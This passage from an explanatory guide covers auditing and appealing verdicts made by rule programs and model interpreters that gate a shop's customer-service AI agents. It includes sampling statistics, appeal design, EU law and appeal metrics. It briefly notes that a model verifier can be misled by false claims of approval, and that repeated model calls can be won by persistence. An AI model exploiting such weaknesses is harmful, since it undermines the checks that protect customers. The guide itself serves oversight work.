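In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a narrower part of the problem, the identity of agents. In August 2026 it began a series of blog posts on agent identity, authentication and authorisation with Fisher and Galluzzo's *Back to the Future: Why Agentic AI Needs a Strong Identity Foundation*. Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* followed in October. The posts are not binding, but agent identity matters for auditing. If the shop's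 five agents all used one login, an auditor could not tell from the "agent" line in record 381 which of them had proposed the refund, or whose instructions it was following.

### Auditing a sample

A program can recompute every verdict under clauses 1 and 2, so the auditor samples only the facts behind them, for example by asking managers whether they really made the approvals in the register. Under clause 3, a person has to read each case, so the work grows with the number of cases.

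Suppose the interpreter one day decides 500 disclosures a day, and the auditor wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its verdicts are wrong. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. The auditor needs this to be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln (1 − e), or roughly 3 / e.

For e = 1%, that is 299 cases. An auditor who finds an error needs a larger sample to support the same bound:

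| Error rate to rule out | No errors found | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The auditor has to choose the sample size and the number of tolerated errors beforehand. If they start with 299 cases, find an error, and keep adding cases until the numbers look acceptable, their confidence in the result is below 95%.

Reviewing 299 cases at ten minutes each takes about 50 hours. Even if the review found no errors, there could still be nearly five wrong verdicts a day. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without an error and about 500 hours, which few organizations would pay for.

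It is cheaper to sample more heavily where errors are likely. Say 90% of disclosures are routine and 10% involve an unusual recipient. The auditor reads 150 of each and finds no errors in the routine group and six (4%) in the unusual one. The estimated overall error rate is

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.4%.

Pooling the 300 cases would give 2%, five times the 0.4% estimate, because unusual cases are over-represented. The true rate could be higher than 0.4%, but the auditor now knows which group needs attention.

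Allowed and denied calls need separate samples too. Customers complain when a call is wrongly refused, but someone whose data went to the wrong firm may never find out, so complaints can't be used to estimate false negatives (calls that were wrongly allowed). The auditor should pick cases at random, and only after the shop has sent off the fingerprint for the period, so that nobody can alter the chosen records first.

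Some conversations will be too long to read in full, and the auditor may want a model to summarise them. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, warn that people can set up such an analysis in many ways, which makes the results harder to reproduce and audit. Their software stores the task description and the list of behaviours to label in a reusable file, and it links each label the model assigns to the turns it came from. An auditor who reads "customer consented" can then open the linked message and check whether Ana agreed.

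## Giving people a way to challenge a verdict

An auditor can use the shop's log to check why the program refused Ana's refund, but Ana, who is without her $140, can't read it. For a challenge to help her, she has to learn of the refusal, have somewhere to dispute it, and get the money if she turns out to be right.

### Who might object

A customer whose request is refused at least knows that something went wrong. Ana asked for money and didn't get it, so she has a reason to complain even if the agent explained nothing.

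The shop may also disagree with its own system's verdicts, for example when a support lead finds that the gate keeps stopping sensible refunds. The shop can read the log, override a verdict and change the policy, so it mainly needs to decide who may do each. If it rents its interpreter from a vendor, it also needs a way to report wrong verdicts to the vendor, because it can't fix the model itself.

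People outside the conversation have a much harder time challenging a verdict. Suppose Ana had the grinder delivered to her brother Tom, and the agent gives Tom's phone number to an insurer that is checking her claim. The interpreter allowed the call, so nobody received a refusal, and Ana got what she wanted. Tom doesn't know that the agent exists and will learn of the disclosure only if the shop tells him. With five unusual disclosures a day, the shop can write to each person concerned. If a disclosure isn't urgent, the shop should write a day before sending the data, so that the person can object in time to prevent it.

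### What a challenge needs

Someone who wants to challenge a verdict needs notice of it, the reasons for it, access to the facts it was based on, review by a person who can reverse it, and a remedy. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) classifies failed challenges in much the same way and adds that reviewers need published criteria, because otherwise they can decide an appeal however they like.

Customers should be told that they can object to a verdict, as well as what the verdict was. Ana may know that the shop refused her but not that she can dispute it. She may not even learn of the refusal, because the agent may offer her a $90 voucher without mentioning it. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should therefore send a notice with the reason and a link for disputing the decision whenever a denial ends a customer's request. It needn't send one for every blocked call, because the agent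 often corrects the call and finishes the job.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron studied American agencies whose software decided claims for public benefits. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), she argued that such software should record the facts and rules behind every step, so that the agency can give people its reasons. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no such record, and people who lost their benefits received notices that explained very little.

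Citron also noticed that if a system offers only fixed choices, better logging of its decisions still won't record what a person tried to say and couldn't. The shop's Cedar record has the same gap. Ana may have written that the shop charged her twice, but the record contains only an order number, an amount and a few database fields. Her challenge should go to the reviewer with the conversation attached and space for her to add what the fields left out.

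Reasons alone don't let a person check the facts. Stewart gives the example of someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 but has no way to verify it. In a set of 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions, challengers with at least partial access to the evidence won 101 of their 109 concluded cases, while those without access won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases people bring, so it can't show how many more people would win with access.

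Stewart proposes a right to rerun the decision with changed inputs, without seeing inside the system. Under clause 1 this is simple. A page could list the amount, the buyer, the approval and the duplicate-charge entry, and show Ana what the verdict would be if any of them were different. With an interpreter, each variation needs several runs, and Ana could use the page to search for wording that produces a "yes", so a member of staff should run the variations for her.

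The reviewer must be able to reverse the verdict, which rules out a support worker who can only repeat the message. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the operator should have to show that its decision was right. That is a reasonable burden for the shop, since it holds the records.

A successful review also has to lead to a remedy. For Ana, that means paying her and correcting any false entry. Tom can't get his privacy back, but the shop can ask the insurer to delete his number, tell him what the insurer replied, and prevent similar disclosures.

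### Four grounds of challenge

A reviewer needs to know what is supposed to be wrong with the verdict, because different faults need different people to fix them.

| Ground | Example | Who settles it | What to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | The payment system lists a duplicate $140 charge as a second purchase | Anyone who can check the payment | The entry, followed by a new verdict |
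| Wrong reading | The interpreter withholds Ana's number from the repair firm collecting her grinder | The privacy officer | The interpreter's instructions, and similar past verdicts |
| Bad clause | The 48-hour ban on payouts after a change of address mostly stops people who have moved house | Whoever owns the policy | The clause, for everyone |
| Deserved exception | The same ban stops Ana, who has already proved her new address | A manager who may waive the clause | This verdict only |

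Ana's original denial fits none of these, because the program applied clause 1 correctly. She needs a manager's approval. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) calls this recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a different outcome, and distinguishes it from contesting a wrong decision. The message "ask a manager" by itself offers only recourse. If the $140 was a duplicate charge, the policy already entitles Ana to the money, and that message would lead her to ask for it as a favour.

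It is hard to tell from a single case whether a clause is bad or the case deserves an exception. When the 48-hour ban stops Ana, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether her situation is unusual. So the shop should record the reason each time a reviewer overturns a verdict. If managers waive the same clause for the same reason several times a month, the clause's owner should rewrite it.

### Designing the procedure

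The shop could promise that customers may contest any decision. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, call this a contestation standard, because someone has to work out the details later. A contestation rule fixes the details in advance, including what the notice must contain and how long the company has to reply. Kaminski and Urban also distinguish procedures that only give people a process from those that specify the grounds on which a challenge can succeed. Together, the two distinctions produce four types. The US law on credit card billing errors, one of their case studies, sets fixed deadlines and lists the errors that cardholders can dispute.

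The shop handles enough similar refund cases to justify a rule, by Kaplow's reasoning about frequent decisions. It might give customers 60 days to object, and promise to answer within three working days and to reverse any verdict based on wrong facts or a misreading of the policy. The shop still has to judge exceptions by a standard, because nobody can list in advance every circumstance that deserves one.

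Almada (2019) argues in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* that contestability should be a requirement at each stage of a system's life, because a system that can't support appeals is hard to repair after launch. On this view, a contestable system lets users and third parties "effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision". Without this requirement, people may lack the information they need to use their rights, and human reviewers may bring biases of their own.

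People can also object before the system makes any decisions. When a model drafts the list of recipients who may get personal data under clause 3, the shop can show the list to support staff and a few customers. If someone points out that it omits repair firms, the shop can deal with the objection in a minute. After launch, the same omission causes many separate refusals, and most of the people affected won't know that the refusals share a cause.

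### What European law provides

If the shop sells to people in the European Union, two provisions might help them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way.

A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Under any of these exceptions, the company may not base a decision on health data or other sensitive categories of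 data without further justification. An interpreter that reads the whole conversation could break this rule, because Ana may have mentioned an illness in it.

Many of an agent's verdicts fall outside Article 22. If the gate blocks a call and the agent corrects it, the block has no effect on Ana. Refusing her $20 probably isn't significant enough to qualify, but refusing to let her pay in instalments might be. The article does little for Tom, because giving his number to an insurer rarely affects him in the way Article 22 requires. Article 15 of the same regulation lets him ask the shop who has received his data, but he would first need some reason to think of asking.

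Almada also asks whether the right covers decisions that a machine effectively shapes and a person signs. The EU's Court of Justice moved towards a broader reading in 2023, when it held in the SCHUFA case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply to the shop even if a manager approves whatever the interpreter recommends. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends looking at the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

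Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can cover decisions that a person makes with a system's help, but it doesn't include a review or a reversal, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

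The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would help credit applicants, but it wouldn't help Ana with her refund, because refunds aren't obviously on the Annex III list and most of the Act's duties for listed systems don't start until December 2027.

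Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed turning it from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, which the digital rights group EDRi (2026) opposes. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop the idea, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 and still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The current article applies until they finish.

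### Arguing with a program and with a model

A formal rule gives Ana a precise reason for the verdict. She can dispute the amount or the missing approval, but if both findings are correct, the program can't consider anything else she writes. She can then argue only that the clause is bad or that she deserves an exception, and only a person can decide either. Citron advised agencies not to automate policies under which people can plead extenuating circumstances that software can't anticipate. Her advice was about software that applied fixed rules, so it doesn't directly apply to a model interpreter, which can consider such a plea.

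With formal rules, people can also argue that the rule in the program differs from the written clause. Citron describes how Colorado's software applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients, contrary to state and federal law. A refusal should therefore quote the clause as well as the program's reason. If Ana reads only "order limit exceeded", she can't tell that the clause exempts duplicate charges and that the programmer forgot the exemption.

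When a challenge exposes a fault like this, everyone subject to the rule benefits. Under the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, American courts decide how much procedure an agency owes someone partly by weighing its cost against that person's stake and the likely gain in accuracy. Citron objects that, for software, courts applying this test count the whole cost of finding a fault but only a tiny part of the benefit. Suppose an engineer spends four hours, at $120 an hour, finding that the 48-hour ban treats a corrected postcode as a change of address. Spending $480 just to release Ana's $20 would not be worthwhile. But if the fault stops two refunds a day, correcting it helps 730 customers in a year, at about 66 cents each.

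Overturning one of an interpreter's verdicts doesn't correct later ones, so the privacy officer also has to change the clause or add the case to the shop's precedents. But an interpreter can weigh arguments that don't fit any predefined field. If the neighbour explains that Ana's parcel contains medicine that must stay cold, the model can take into account that a quick phone call might be necessary.

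A model interpreting a policy can't tell whether the claims in an appeal are true, so false ones can mislead it. PolicyGuard's verifier, for example, made more mistakes when users falsely claimed a supervisor's approval. Before the model considers an appeal, a program or a member of staff should check each new claim against the records and mark it as confirmed or unconfirmed.

### Whether a second model call is an appeal

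The easiest way to handle an objection is to ask a model again. If the same model gets the same text, the customer gets another draw from the same distribution and can win by persistence, without any new argument. If the interpreter denies a request in 60% of runs, a second call reverses 40% of the denials, and a customer allowed three more tries succeeds 78% of the time. Even if the interpreter denies the request in 96% of runs, ten more tries give about a one-in-three chance of an "allow".

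A different model with no access to the first verdict is a better check, particularly if the customer has supplied new evidence, but it may still misread the policy in the same way. By the AEPD's criteria, it could be competent and diligent, but it has no authority to waive or rewrite a clause, so it can't resolve challenges on two of the four grounds. Where Article 22 requires human intervention, additional model calls don't meet the requirement. Claude Code hands decisions back to its user after repeated blocks, but this isn't an appeal, because the agent's failed attempts trigger the handover whether or not anybody objects.

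A second model is still useful as a filter. If the first model mistakenly blocks a refund that is within the limit, the second could release it, since wrongly releasing a small refund costs little. It shouldn't release personal data, and a customer it turns down should be able to reach a person.

The person reviewing a challenge may just agree with the computer. Citron calls this automation bias and expects it to affect hearing officers generally, so replacing one officer with another won't remove it. She recommends training reviewers about the bias and requiring them to explain in detail how far they relied on the system's findings. The shop could also show reviewers the facts and the customer's argument first, and reveal the computer's verdict only after they have written down their own.

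### Measuring appeals

The shop should calculate the share of people notified from the enforcement point's log, because the complaints inbox covers only people who complained. Suppose the log shows 1,000 denials and 150 unusual disclosures in one month. If 920 of the refused customers (92%) received a reason and a way to object, but only 30 of the people whose data the agent shared (20%) did, the combined share would be 83%. Reporting only that figure would obscure how rarely people like Tom are notified.

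The shop should measure time to decision from the objection until the customer has the money or a final refusal. It should report the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median, and list the cases still open. Otherwise a team can improve its figures by leaving the hard cases unanswered.

The overturn rate, the share of decided appeals in which reviewers reverse the verdict, doesn't measure the share of all verdicts that were wrong. Say customers appeal 50 of the 1,000 denials and reviewers overturn 20, a rate of 40%. That doesn't mean 400 denials were wrong, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. More than 20 could have been wrong, though, because not everyone appeals. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal, some because they didn't know how and others because they didn't expect a reply.

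To find the mistakes nobody appealed, reviewers can take a random sample of 200 from the other 950 denials. If they find 6 wrong, or 3%, the estimate is

wrong denials ≈ 20 + 950 × (6 / 200) = 48.5.

About 49 of the 1,000 denials were therefore wrong, or 4.9%. Appeals corrected 20 of them, about 41%, which is close to the overturn rate only by coincidence. The estimate is based on just six errors, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 80.

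The estimate also assumes that the reviewers are right. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* says that individual appeals can add errors as well as remove them, and that the results depend on who appeals. It gives the example of school grades, where appeals would probably make the outcome more regressive. It argues for treating an appeal as a complaint that the whole system works badly. The shop can do both by paying the customer who complained and then checking the denials nobody appealed for the same fault, which a program can do exhaustively if the rule is formal.

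Appeals also reveal wrong refusals but not wrong disclosures. Citron describes the reverse problem with the US "No Fly" list. Officials might study and fix the matching software if a terrorist boarded a plane, but probably wouldn't if the software flagged a four-year-old. If the shop's privacy officer loosens clause 3 after each overturned refusal and never hears about a wrong disclosure, the clause will gradually permit too much. Before changing the clause, the officer should review the overturned refusals together with any errors in the auditor's sample of allowed disclosures.
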